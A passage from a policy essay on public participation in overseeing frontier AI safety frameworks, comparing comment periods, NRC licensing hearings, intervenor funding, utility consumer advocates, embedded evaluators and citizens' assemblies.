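Aaronson and Moreno's verdict is harder to accept for Australia. The government held roundtables and a virtual town hall, answered particular submissions in its published response, and linked public concerns to measures such as a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. They counted this only as acknowledgement because, in their view, none of the three governments really changed its policies. They also criticise all three for hearing from far less than 1% of their populations. That is a serious weakness if a government wants to know what the public thinks, but it matters less for a safety plan, because one engineer's good objection may be more useful than thousands of signatures.

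A larger turnout does not guarantee more influence. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments in about five weeks from AI companies, trade associations, universities and many individuals. Writers and artists objected to companies training models on copyrighted work, but the plan published that July did not mention copyright. It did include measures the industry had requested, such as faster permits for data centres, which the administration already favoured. The White House had not published a draft, so nobody could compare the plan before and after the comments.

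The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models left a better public record. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, and the independent experts who wrote the code published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. In the third draft, the experts moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list. Civil society groups protested, but the final code did not move it back. Campaigners also complained that developers had separate workshops with the drafters. The published drafts let critics see the change and object before the code was final, though they do not show who persuaded the experts to make it.

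### Comments written with AI

In June 2025 the air pollution authority for greater Los Angeles voted seven to five against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 messages opposing the fees had come through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI help with writing letters, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprinted a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The authority usually gets only a handful of comments on a proposal. Its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators later asked for an investigation.

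The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because nobody has established how the campaign used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many messages were false. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a threat of legal action from a federal prosecutor. The most troubling allegation is that somebody sent letters in other people's names, which would be just as wrong if a human had written them.

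In 2023, the US tax agency, the IRS, proposed a rule on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. GAO reports that AI makes duplicates harder to find because it can word the same point differently for each person. The IRS cannot identify AI-written comments and has no policy for handling them. Its officials said the volume did not substantially delay the rule, because they had enough staff at the time.

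AI may also help people who find official documents hard to read. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants drafted comments on a policy proposal with or without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and comments written with its help received higher quality ratings. But participants who used it did not understand the policy any better. Arsenault and Kreps also worry that well-resourced groups may gain the most from such tools.

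Officials can therefore learn less than before from how well a comment is written. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argues that rulemaking procedure treats writing as a sign of intellectual engagement, and that easy AI drafting undermines this assumption. For a safety plan, the quality of an objection matters more than who or what wrote it. The agency should want to know that a developer has left out a test, even if a language model identified the omission. It should give no weight to how many people make the same point, and it can question a commenter if it doubts that they stand behind an objection. At an IRS hearing in July 2025, two members of the public spoke by telephone, and five officials could ask them follow-up questions. One official said an answer had helped her.

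### A comment period with a duty to reply

The two designs below are extrapolated from the procedures for federal rules and reactor licences, and neither has a track record in AI. The time limits in the first are illustrative.

A developer that wanted to remove a test for biological risk from its framework would first have to send an agency the new text, with each change marked and explained. The agency would publish the text, and anyone would have 30 days to comment. The developer would then have 21 days to answer every significant point in writing, and the agency would have another 14 days to check that it had done so. The old framework would stay in force during these 65 days. A new framework would go through the same steps before the developer could rely on it, but a change that only added safeguards could take effect at once.

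The law would have to define carefully what counts as weakening a plan. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it also promised regular reports on risk. A developer could easily present a change like this as an improvement. It would be safer to require a comment period whenever a revision removes or softens any commitment, whatever else it adds.

The developer's replies might have little substance. In rulemaking, an agency defends its own rule, and a court can send the rule back if the defence is poor. Here the developer would defend its own plan, and an agency that could check only for completeness would have to accept any answer, however bad. A written answer would still have some value. California already penalises materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that invented a reason for dropping the test would risk a penalty. Critics, journalists and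 legislators would also have a specific answer to examine.

Developers might respond by promising less. A company that expected a public argument every time it weakened a commitment might keep its first framework vague, so that it never had to weaken one. Comments on new frameworks would expose the vagueness, but fixing it would require someone with the power to reject the text.

### A hearing on specific objections

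In the second design, an agency would have to approve the framework, and a panel could overturn the approval. The biologist who noticed the missing test would file something like an NRC contention. She would point to the gap, explain why the test matters, and attach evidence, perhaps a published experiment in which an earlier model helped people with the technique. The developer and the agency's staff would answer, and she could reply. A panel of a lawyer, a machine-learning engineer and a specialist in the disputed risk would decide whether to admit her objection.

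If the panel admitted the objection, both sides would submit written testimony and the panel would question their experts. It could then uphold the framework, order the developer to add the test, or send the plan back to the agency. The panel would reject objections based only on a general fear of superintelligence, as a licensing board rejects those based only on a general fear of radiation. Large numbers of AI-written objections would be less of a problem than in a comment period, because each would need its own evidence and a person prepared to defend it.

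The biologist would also have to name a legal requirement that the framework failed to meet, and current American law contains none. Technical standards could eventually supply one. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a standard for managing the risks of the most advanced models. If a law made developers follow that standard, the panel could correct a framework that left out a required test. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has promoted the project. If critics leave the drafting to companies, the standard may require very little.

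Objectors would also have trouble getting evidence. Neighbours of a proposed reactor can hire a hydrologist to study the river before construction, but outsiders usually cannot test an AI model before its release. They would have to argue from older models or the developer's own results, so objections to a plan's methods would be easier to support than predictions about what the next model will do.

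### Hearings that outlast the model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 about five months later, in November. The table treats that gap as 150 days and shows what would have happened if a challenge had begun with the first release and followed the NRC's new targets.

| Procedure | Length | Position when Fable 5.2 appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period described above | 65 days | Finished almost three months earlier |
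| NRC Expedited track | 147 to 162 days | Finishing at about the same time |
| NRC Focused track | 217 days | More than two months to go |
| NRC Standard track | 262 days | Almost four months to go |

A frontier model is more like a new reactor design than a small increase in a reactor's power, so the Standard track is the natural comparison. The NRC's targets may also be optimistic. They cover only the first round of objections, and nobody has completed a hearing under the new rule. In its March proposal, the NRC admitted that it had often extended deadlines for ordinary reasons, such as the complexity of an application.

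Reviewing the framework instead of each model would ease the problem. Anthropic weakened its security standard on 14 May 2025 and replaced the whole framework on 24 February 2026. A Standard hearing that opened on 14 May 2025 would have ended on 31 January 2026, 24 days before the replacement. The ruling would have lasted only those 24 days, but the next framework would have had to start from it.

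In the Perry case, a reactor's licence contained curves that limit the pressure and temperature of its cooling system. The owner wanted to move the curves into a separate report that the licence would refer to. Under such arrangements, the NRC approves the method for calculating the limits, and the owner can update the numbers without a new licence amendment. An AI agency could likewise approve a developer's method for testing models and let the developer apply it to each release.

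The drawback is that challengers get their main opportunity early, when they know least. A framework may describe a sound method that the developer then applies badly to a particular model. An auditor could check for that after each release, and a narrow complaint procedure could cover failures to follow the approved method. Neither would help if the method had become obsolete, so the law would also need to let people challenge it again when they had significant new evidence.

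### Releasing a model during a challenge

A legislature could also let the developer release the model while the challenge continued. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a similar approach to changes that involve "no significant hazards consideration". According to the NRC's Perry notice, such a change must not significantly increase the probability or consequences of a previously evaluated accident, create the possibility of a different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. If the NRC finds that a change meets these criteria, the change can take effect immediately, and any hearing comes later. NRC rules do not let challengers demand a hearing on that finding.

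To apply the test to Fable 5.2, an agency would compare the model with Fable 5. It might be able to show that known risks had not grown much and that the safeguards were at least as strong. It would have more trouble ruling out a new kind of accident, because developers build new models to do things the old ones could not. If the agency read that part of the test strictly, almost every important release would have to wait for a hearing, while a loose reading would almost always put the hearing after the release.

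Settling objections before a release matters most when nobody can undo the release. A company can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026, though this hurts its customers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, no ruling can recall the copies. A sensible law would therefore require the agency to settle admitted objections before a developer could publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, but would let developers release most hosted models without waiting.

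Even with hosted models, an early release would put pressure on the panel, because hospitals and banks might have built services on the model by the time the panel ruled. The panel should be able to order a partial remedy, such as blocking certain biological requests until the developer has run the missing test.

### Access to secret evidence

Developers can black out parts of their frameworks, and their detailed test results may be even more sensitive. This is hard to handle in a comment period because an agency cannot have thousands of strangers sign confidentiality agreements. Commenters would have to work from the public version, as people who request a redacted Seveso report do. The developer might tell the biologist that it already runs her test and describes it in a passage she cannot see. The agency should then have to read the passage and say publicly whether that is true.

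A hearing has few enough participants to allow controlled access to protected documents. In the Perry case, anyone who needed such documents to write a contention had ten days from the notice to request them. Requesters had to explain how the licence change could harm them and why the public versions were not enough. NRC staff then had ten days to decide whether the requester was likely to have standing and had a legitimate need for the documents.

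The rules for access depend on the type of document. A 2008 notice by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts proprietary, confidential commercial and security-related information in one category. To see it, a person may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement or accept a protective order, in which a judge sets the conditions for using the documents. The company has five days to challenge a decision by the commission's staff to grant access. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations describes an electronic docket that shows public filings to everyone and protected ones only to authorised participants.

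A stricter category, safeguards information, covers matters such as a plant's physical security. Each person who wants to see it must show a need to know, have or hire the technical competence to use it, give fingerprints, pay $403 and pass a background check. Recipients must store the documents securely or read them at an approved location. Anyone refused access can appeal. People granted access normally have at least 25 days afterwards to file a contention.

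Protective orders would probably work for AI trade secrets, since courts already use them when technology companies sue each other. The main danger is that a competitor would join the case to read a rival's methods. A panel could limit access to outside lawyers and experts who do no work for competitors, though that would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to disclose. A full record of a biological test might include instructions that the developer wants to keep from terrorists. But the biologist could argue that a test was missing without seeing those instructions, as long as she knew which techniques the developer had tested, what result would have triggered extra safeguards, and whether the model had reached it. The panel's own specialist could examine the rest in private and confirm that the summary was accurate.

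The stricter NRC procedure would be too slow. Its target schedule allows until day 190 for the background check and the draft confidentiality terms. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 within that time. An AI agency could avoid most of that wait by vetting a group of experts in advance. It could also pause its deadlines when secrecy delays a challenger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a presiding officer in a case about the McGuire and Catawba reactors gave people more time to request a hearing because security information had become unavailable.

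Challengers must also know what to ask for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that broad requests for safeguards information are unlikely to succeed, and an outsider may not know that a worrying test result exists. A hearing law could go further than California's rule on explaining redactions and require a list of the withheld documents, with the subject and date of each.

None of this would give the biologist access to classified files. A protective order from an AI panel could not give her a security clearance, and the federal government has decided to keep secret its own system for testing new models. If the decisive evidence came from that system, she could take part only if the government agreed to clear her or release a summary.

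## Public advocates and funding for challengers

A biologist who notices a missing test in a developer's framework has little to gain from spending months on a hearing. If she wins, she will be slightly safer, but so will people who did none of the work. The developer alone would bear the cost of losing, so it will pay for lawyers and experts she cannot afford.

A utility has far more at stake in electricity pricing decisions than any single household does. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, estimated that regulators allow utilities smaller profits in US states that have an office representing consumers. The difference is worth $7.9 million a year to the average utility but only $6.12 a year to an average household, which is too little to justify hiring a financial expert.

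A catastrophic risk may be spread just as thinly across people. Suppose a test would spare every American a one-in-a-million annual chance of dying. The second illustration in the section on standing implies this figure if the test prevents a tenth of the danger. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the test would be worth about $13 a year to each person and more than $4 billion a year to the country.

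Governments can pay a public advocate, an official or office that represents the public before a regulator. They can also fund outside groups, which then hire their own experts and choose their own objections. An advocate's office can build expertise over many cases, but it usually presents a single view, and a government can appoint someone timid to run it. Grants can support several views, but they often last for only one proceeding, and whoever awards them may favour agreeable groups.

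### Why the NRC pays no intervenors

In February 1976 GAO, Congress's audit office, advised the NRC that it could reimburse intervenors in limited circumstances. The opinion contained two versions of the test for reimbursement. The stricter version required the NRC to find that it could not make a legally required decision without paying for someone's participation. The looser version required only that the intervenor could not afford to take part and was needed to represent opposing views adequately.

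The NRC chose the stricter version that November and said it could not imagine a case that would meet it. Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977) sets out its reasons. The agency doubted that paid intervenors would add much more than unpaid ones, because reactor safety was well understood and its own staff examined applications diligently. It also expected funding to cause delays and cost perhaps several million dollars. It made one exception, asking Congress for $200,000 to fund participants in a rulemaking on plutonium fuel, where many of the issues were new.

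Commissioner Victor Gilinsky dissented. In his experience, intervenors had pushed the agency into necessary action and often offered a perspective it would otherwise have lacked.

A little over two years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The accident undermined the NRC's confidence in its own reviews, though nobody can know whether a paid intervenor would have exposed the causes, such as poor operator training. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, concluded in October 1979 that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first. It proposed an Office of Hearing Counsel within a restructured agency. The office would stay out of the informal talks that staff usually held with applicants, then join the hearing as an objective party and make sure the board dealt with vital safety issues. It could appeal if the board ruled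 against it.

The hearing counsel would not have represented the neighbours, and the Kemeny Commission's licensing proposals included no money for intervenors. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, went further in January 1980 and recommended both an office of public counsel and funding for intervenors.

Congress's spending act for fiscal 1981 barred the NRC from using the money to "pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate" intervenors. GAO quoted this ban when it reviewed a one-year NRC pilot of procedural help for intervenors. The NRC's general counsel argued that free hearing transcripts for all parties would make licensing more efficient. According to GAO's *Propriety of Procedural Cost Reduction Program for Intervenors Instituted by NRC*, the plan was not really a cost reduction programme.

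The ban also applied to groups that asked for money afterwards. The non-profit Business and Professional People for the Public Interest had opposed the Bailly reactor in Indiana. When the utility cancelled the plant, the group claimed $251,853.95 under a law that lets some parties recover their costs from the government. The NRC refused because of the ban, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in an opinion by Judge Robert Bork.

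GAO's *Whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission May Pay Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (1988) concluded that the ban did not stop the NRC from paying a court award to a party that had successfully challenged one of its rules, because that party was not an intervenor. The NRC could therefore reimburse a group that beat it in court, but not an intervenor that helped it find a mistake in a licence application. In 1992 Congress extended the ban to all later spending acts of the same kind.

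### The Federal Trade Commission's programme

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, did pay outsiders to take part in its proceedings. The Comptroller General found in 1972 that the FTC had some power to set up a funding programme, but it declined to do so on its own. In 1975 Congress gave it explicit authority and $1 million. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*, the money could cover lawyers, expert witnesses and other costs for people who could not afford to take part and whose interest nobody else would adequately represent.

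The law professor Barry Boyer evaluated the programme in 1981 and thought that some funded groups had made useful contributions, but that the value of the contributions varied. Several of the rules the groups had worked on were still unfinished or in court, so it was easier to judge their submissions than to judge whether those submissions had led to better rules.

The programme was politically difficult from the start, because the agency wanted stricter rules and was paying groups that often wanted them too. In 1980 Congress reserved a quarter of the money for businesses the rules would affect and for those businesses' representatives. It repealed the programme in 1994.

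### Canada's Participant Funding Program

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) has funded people to take part in its hearings since 2011. The CNSC describes itself in *The Participant Funding Program* as the only nuclear regulator in the world with such a programme. Individuals, Indigenous groups and non-profit organisations can apply if they have something relevant to contribute, such as local knowledge or a technical analysis. The money can pay for experts, travel, meetings and translation, but is not meant to cover every cost.

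A committee of up to three outsiders reviews the applications and recommends how much each applicant should get. The regulator created the committee partly to avoid the appearance of bias, but a CNSC vice-president still makes the final decision on which of the regulator's critics to fund. Nuclear licensees pay for the funding through their fees.

One funding round in 2023 concerned a small reactor that Ontario Power Generation wanted to build at Darlington, east of Toronto. The company already had an environmental assessment for the site, and the hearing was to decide whether that assessment covered the reactor it had since chosen. The CNSC offered up to $100,000 (Canadian figures are in Canadian dollars). Eleven applicants requested $342,825.43 in total. According to the CNSC's *Participant Funding Program decision*, nine recipients shared up to $113,220.63, about a third of the amount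 requested. The awards ranged from $3,000 for Gordon Edwards, a long-standing critic of nuclear power, to $21,231.20 for the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. Four Indigenous groups received almost two thirds of the money.

These sums can pay for a focused report, but hardly for a full American-style intervention. The Bailly group alone claimed more than twice the total for the Darlington funding round, even before adjusting for inflation. In April 2024 the CNSC ruled that the old assessment covered the new reactor.

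CNSC's *Participant Funding Program Evaluation Final Report* (2015) provides the best evidence on the programme's effects. It counts the questions that members of the Commission, the tribunal that decides licences, asked in response to each intervention at seven hearings. The 31 funded interventions prompted about 20 questions each, and the 156 unfunded ones about five each. The report treats this difference as a sign that funded interventions were more valuable.

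The funding may not have caused this large difference, because the committee had picked applicants it expected to be useful, and they might have drawn more questions even without funding. A question can also expose a weak submission. CNSC staff told the evaluators that some interventions contained technical errors, which the operator or staff then had to correct.

In 2013 the Canadian Environmental Law Association used a $4,500 grant to examine emergency planning at the Pickering nuclear plant. It objected that residents had not received potassium iodide pills, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and that the evacuation plans were inadequate. Members of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) asked 12 questions and in their decision praised the group's "thorough review of emergency management in Ontario". According to the CNSC, much of its later direction on emergency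 planning outside the plant reflected the discussion the group had started. In 2014 the CNSC required operators to make sure that homes near their plants received the pills in advance. The group probably helped, but the 2011 Fukushima accident had already made emergency planning a priority. CNSC staff had also chosen the case as an example of an effective intervention, so it does not show what a typical grant achieves.

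The evaluators interviewed 24 people, all of them CNSC staff, managers or members of the funding committee. Only 11% of applicants answered the evaluators' survey. Of the 11 who commented on the selection process, four called it clear and fair, and four complained that it was unclear or inconsistent.

Participation has grown from 10 or 11 funded recipients in the programme's first year to 88 in 2019–20, when spending reached $1,125,192 and exceeded the budget for the first time. But the CNSC's *Audit Report of the Participant Funding Program*, which covers that year and the next, describes no system for tracking whether the programme was achieving its intended results. Staff wrote reports on how useful each funded intervention had been, and the funding committee used them when considering later applications. The auditors also found that the CNSC had missed its target for timely funding, which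 can leave participants hiring experts too late for them to do much.

The evidence shows that funding brought more people into the hearings. Funding probably also improved some decisions, but nobody has compared similar cases with and without it to find out how often.

### State utility consumer advocates

Public advocates have a stronger record in electricity regulation. Sixteen US states created a consumer advocate for utilities in the 1970s, when fuel costs were pushing up bills, and another 17 had followed by 2003. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, legislatures created them because individual customers could not realistically take part in complicated proceedings. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that a state's political conditions influenced whether it created an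 advocate more than its economic conditions did.

Governors appoint the utility advocate in 15 states and attorneys general in seven. The money comes from the state budget or a fee on utility bills, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. It could join rate reviews, in which a state commission decides what a utility may charge. It received everything the utility filed in these cases and could appeal to the state courts.

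A case from Illinois shows what an advocate can do with these rights. In 2006 the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return on equity, the profit rate for its shareholders, of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, a non-profit advocate, hired an expert who used a different method to argue for a much lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The commission set the return at 10.045%, below its staff's figure, and commented on the value of the board's approach.

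To find out whether this was typical, Fremeth and colleagues studied 1,349 rate reviews of 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. Utilities can often choose when to ask for a review, so comparing the results directly would have been misleading. A review was 14 percentage points less likely in a state with an advocate, which suggests that utilities waited when they expected opposition. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each utility was to have a review in a given year and used that estimate to adjust the comparison of returns. They also controlled for lasting differences between states.

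Public advocates lowered utilities' allowed return by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 13.5%. This cost an average utility $7.9 million in 2007, or 3.7% of its operating income. The effect was larger for utilities that dominated their state's market, perhaps because advocates concentrated their limited resources on them.

The main weakness is that the researchers knew whether a state had an advocate but not what the advocate did in each case. A state that creates an advocate may also be turning against its utilities in other ways, so the researchers used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. This raised the estimate to 0.83 points. But a state willing to create an ombudsman may also appoint regulators who favour consumers, so the method may not have removed the problem.

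Fourteen states created their advocates in the 1980s, around the time allowed returns began to fall nationwide. The researchers adjusted for interest rates, which explain much of the fall, but other national changes could still have inflated the estimate.

Even so, this evidence is better than the Canadian programme's, because it concerns decisions instead of attendance. It does not show that the decisions were better, because lower profits help customers today but could discourage investment that customers will need later. An advocate's effect on AI safety would be even harder to measure, because no single number corresponds to the allowed return and the worst outcomes may never occur.

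### A public advocate for AI

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not create a public advocate. The design below adapts the powers of utility advocates and applies lessons from the funding programmes, but nobody has tried it for AI. Like the hearing in the previous section, it assumes that an agency must approve each developer's framework.

A bipartisan panel would draw up a shortlist of candidates for public advocate. The president would nominate one of them, and the Senate would confirm the nominee for a single seven-year term, so the advocate would not need to please anyone to win reappointment. The term might not protect the advocate from dismissal, since President Trump has removed members of independent commissions before their terms ended. A state could avoid that risk by creating its own advocate, but it could not give them power over federal decisions.

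The largest developers would fund the office through a fee. For example, an office with 40 staff and a $20 million budget would cost six developers about $3.3 million each. The budget would be at least ten times that of a typical utility advocate, but engineers who can evaluate frontier models are expensive. The fee should go straight to the office. In Canada, the fees that recover the cost of participant funding go to the treasury, so when demand exceeded the budget, the regulator had to take money from its other work. Relying on annual spending acts carries another danger, because Congress stopped payments to intervenors at the NRC with one sentence in such an act.

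The advocate would automatically receive unredacted safety frameworks, test results, incident reports and audits, as utility advocates receive rate filings. Staff would work under a protective order, and some would need security clearances to see the government's classified tests. Congress set a precedent in 2015 by requiring the secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance to keep a list of outsiders, eligible for clearances, who could argue before it.

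If the biologist sent in her objection, the advocate could check the passages she cannot see. If the test was missing, the advocate could require the developer to explain the omission within 21 days, and the agency to explain why it approved the framework without the test. Both answers would be public, except for details that could help someone misuse a model.

Formal questions would not be enough if the important decisions were made elsewhere. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that utility advocates now also work through task forces, public meetings and legislative hearings. A public advocate for AI oversight would need the right to attend technical discussions like those the European Commission holds with developers, or at least to see a record of them.

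A public advocate could take an objection to the hearing panel and, if the law explicitly allowed it, appeal to a court. Current state laws set no standard of adequacy, so a challenge could succeed only against a developer that broke its own framework.

**Protection against capture.** The advocate's staff might hope for a well-paid job at a developer, so the law could bar them from taking one for two years after they leave. A similar ban on hiring people from developers would be a mistake, because it would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Qualified groups should still be able to take over any objection the advocate declines to pursue, and part of the budget could fund them. An independent committee would choose the recipients, and neither the advocate nor the regulator should be able to overrule it, unlike in Canada.

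### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders already see more of the leading developers' work than the public can. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. A month later, in "Our first phase of embedded assessments", OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a specified area of work.

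| | Embedded assessors | The proposed AI advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | The developer, by agreement with the assessor | The president, from a panel's shortlist, with Senate approval |
| What can they see? | What the agreement allows | Whatever the law requires the developer to hand over |
| Can they publish? | Yes. Anthropic can require narrow redactions; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Yes, with redactions that the hearing panel can review |
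| Must the developer answer them? | No law requires it | Yes, in writing and by a deadline |
| Can they challenge the framework? | They have no special right to | Yes, before the panel and in court |
| Whom do they represent? | Themselves, as technical experts | The public, on safety |

The assessors have access similar to that of bank examiners, but not the same authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can give a bank orders, while the assessors are there at the company's invitation. The assessors' right to publish is still valuable, because an embarrassing report could change what a developer does without a legal order.

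Assessors are also more likely than an advocate to notice a problem early because they can watch the work as it happens. An advocate with a small staff would depend on reports like theirs to decide what to pursue. If METR reported that a developer had skipped a biological test, the advocate could demand an explanation and, if necessary, a ruling. Developers might respond by giving assessors less access. A law could prevent this by making access compulsory, which would make the assessors' role more like that of bank examiners.

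### One office and a divided public

The public disagrees about AI, so one office cannot represent everyone's views. A patient hoping for a new drug may want a capable model released quickly, while a neighbour may want it held back until every test is complete. If the advocate argues for delay, the patient, as a member of the public, helps pay for a lawyer to argue against what the patient wants.

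Utility advocates have the same difficulty. Arkansas law requires its advocate to represent "all classes" of customers, but households, shops and factories compete over how to divide a utility's costs. Elected politicians usually choose the advocates, and households have the most votes. Fremeth and colleagues found that households paid less relative to businesses in states with an advocate. This saved a household about $42 a year, compared with $6.12 from lower utility profits, though the estimate relies on only three states that created an advocate during the period studied.

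Representation is no more even without a public advocate. The Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) describes a system in which large industrial and commercial organisations dominated consumer representation. In AI, developers would be the best-represented party at any hearing, and they would usually argue for early release themselves.

A narrow mandate would reduce the problem. The law could limit the advocate to finding gaps, errors and broken promises in safety plans, and leave Congress to decide how much risk is acceptable. The patient and the neighbour could both want to know that a test was missing, even if they disagreed about whether to wait for it. When a remedy would delay a release, the advocate should have to state what users would likely lose.

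One advocate cannot represent every side of the remaining disagreements. Seven states have more than one utility advocate, including Illinois, which has both its attorney general and the Citizens Utility Board. An AI law could do something similar by giving grants to other groups, including patients' groups or hospitals that oppose the advocate.

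## Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly could include both the patient who wants a new model quickly and the neighbour who wants it held back, whereas a public advocate would have to choose between them. Its organisers choose a few dozen people by lot, help them learn about a problem, and ask them to agree on recommendations. One Irish assembly recommended repealing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the repeal in a 2018 referendum, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) recounts.

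### Choosing and briefing the members

In November 2025 a research centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the assembly worked.

To choose the members, the organisers first wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 said they wanted to take part and were free for all four days. The organisers then drew 40 names from those 177, adjusting each volunteer's odds so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views.

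The organisers adjusted the odds of selection because volunteers are not typical of the population. About 49% of volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 37.5% of the final 40 members, so roughly 17% of university-educated volunteers got a place, against 28% of the rest. But organisers can correct only for traits they measure, and the 2.5% of invitees who volunteered may have cared far more about AI than those who did not.

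On the first weekend, the members questioned an EPFL professor, a speaker from a digital-policy association and two members of parliament from different parties. Facilitators split the assembly members into small groups and pointed out unequal speaking time. On the second weekend, the members narrowed eight clusters of issues to five, drafted proposals and voted where they disagreed. They edited the final wording together on a large screen. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

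An assembly has more influence if a public authority has promised to reply. The council of Snohomish County, in Washington state, agreed before its 2026 AI assembly to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The Swiss organisers could only promise to publicise the proposals and look for ways to use them.

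### A sample of the people at risk

When a danger threatens everyone in a country, it is hard to decide who may object in a court or a licensing hearing. A citizens' assembly avoids this difficulty because any random group of residents is a sample of the people exposed, and no member has to prove an individual injury.

The size of the group determines which views it is likely to include. If 10% of the population hold some view, a purely random group of 40 has about a 1.5% chance of including nobody who holds it. If 1% hold it, the chance is about 67%.

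A citizens' assembly can find out what the public exposed to a risk wants, but it is a poor way to search for mistakes in a safety plan, because people chosen by lot are unlikely to have rare knowledge. If one adult in 10,000 could notice that a developer's framework leaves out an important biological test, a random group of 100 people would have about a 1% chance of including such a person.

### The French climate convention

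Researchers have measured the effect of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate unusually closely. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who were accredited observers, reported on it in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022). President Emmanuel Macron launched the convention in 2019 after the yellow vest protests against policies that many people thought unfair, including environmental ones. The prime minister asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The convention lasted nine months, cost €6.7 million and produced 149 proposals.

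Macron had promised to send the proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum, the German broadcaster DW reported. In June 2020 he accepted 146 and rejected three: a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Counts differ on what happened to the 146 he accepted.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French government | Early 2021 | Proposals carried out or under way | 75 implemented and 71 in progress |
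| Extinction Rebellion UK, a campaign group | June 2021 | Proposals included in the climate bill | 46, of which 17 only partially |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, academic researchers | 2025 | Proposals adopted by any means | 20% implemented and another 51% in modified form |

The government's figures in *Citizen's panel slams French government response to reducing emissions* (2021) add up to 146, so they leave out the three proposals Macron had rejected. They also count unfinished work as progress. Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2021) covers a single bill, but the government was also using other policy instruments, as IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* explains. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith had four more years of decisions to examine in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (2025).

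The counts also treat weakened proposals differently. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but parliament set the limit at two and a half hours. An official could count this as implemented even if a disappointed member saw it as a broken promise. In February 2021 the members rated the government's response an average of 3.4 out of 10 on housing and 3.7 on transport.

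Adoption also doesn't prove influence, because a government can pick the proposals it already liked. Averchenkova and colleagues found some evidence of this, since the government preferred incentives to regulation. But they also found that several proposals were not part of the established political debate before the convention met, so the members probably put some new ideas on the agenda.

France may be an unusually favourable case. Giraudet and colleagues reviewed research on nearly 200 assemblies and similar panels and concluded that most had little effect, because politicians picked the recommendations that suited them. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) also found that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy.

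### Assemblies, panels and forums on AI

Companies and public bodies have asked groups of citizens about AI since 2023, though many of these exercises lacked part of the full method. The table lists six.

| Exercise | Participants | Who set the question | Subject | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution experiment, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | How a chatbot should behave | A research model, and later one principle in Claude's constitution |
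| Meta community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Meta | How chatbots should treat users | Meta kept the final say |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 | Connected by Data, a campaign group | The debates around the UK's AI Safety Summit | The government had not commissioned it and owed it no reply |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | The Belgian government | The EU's approach to AI | The EU had already agreed the AI Act |
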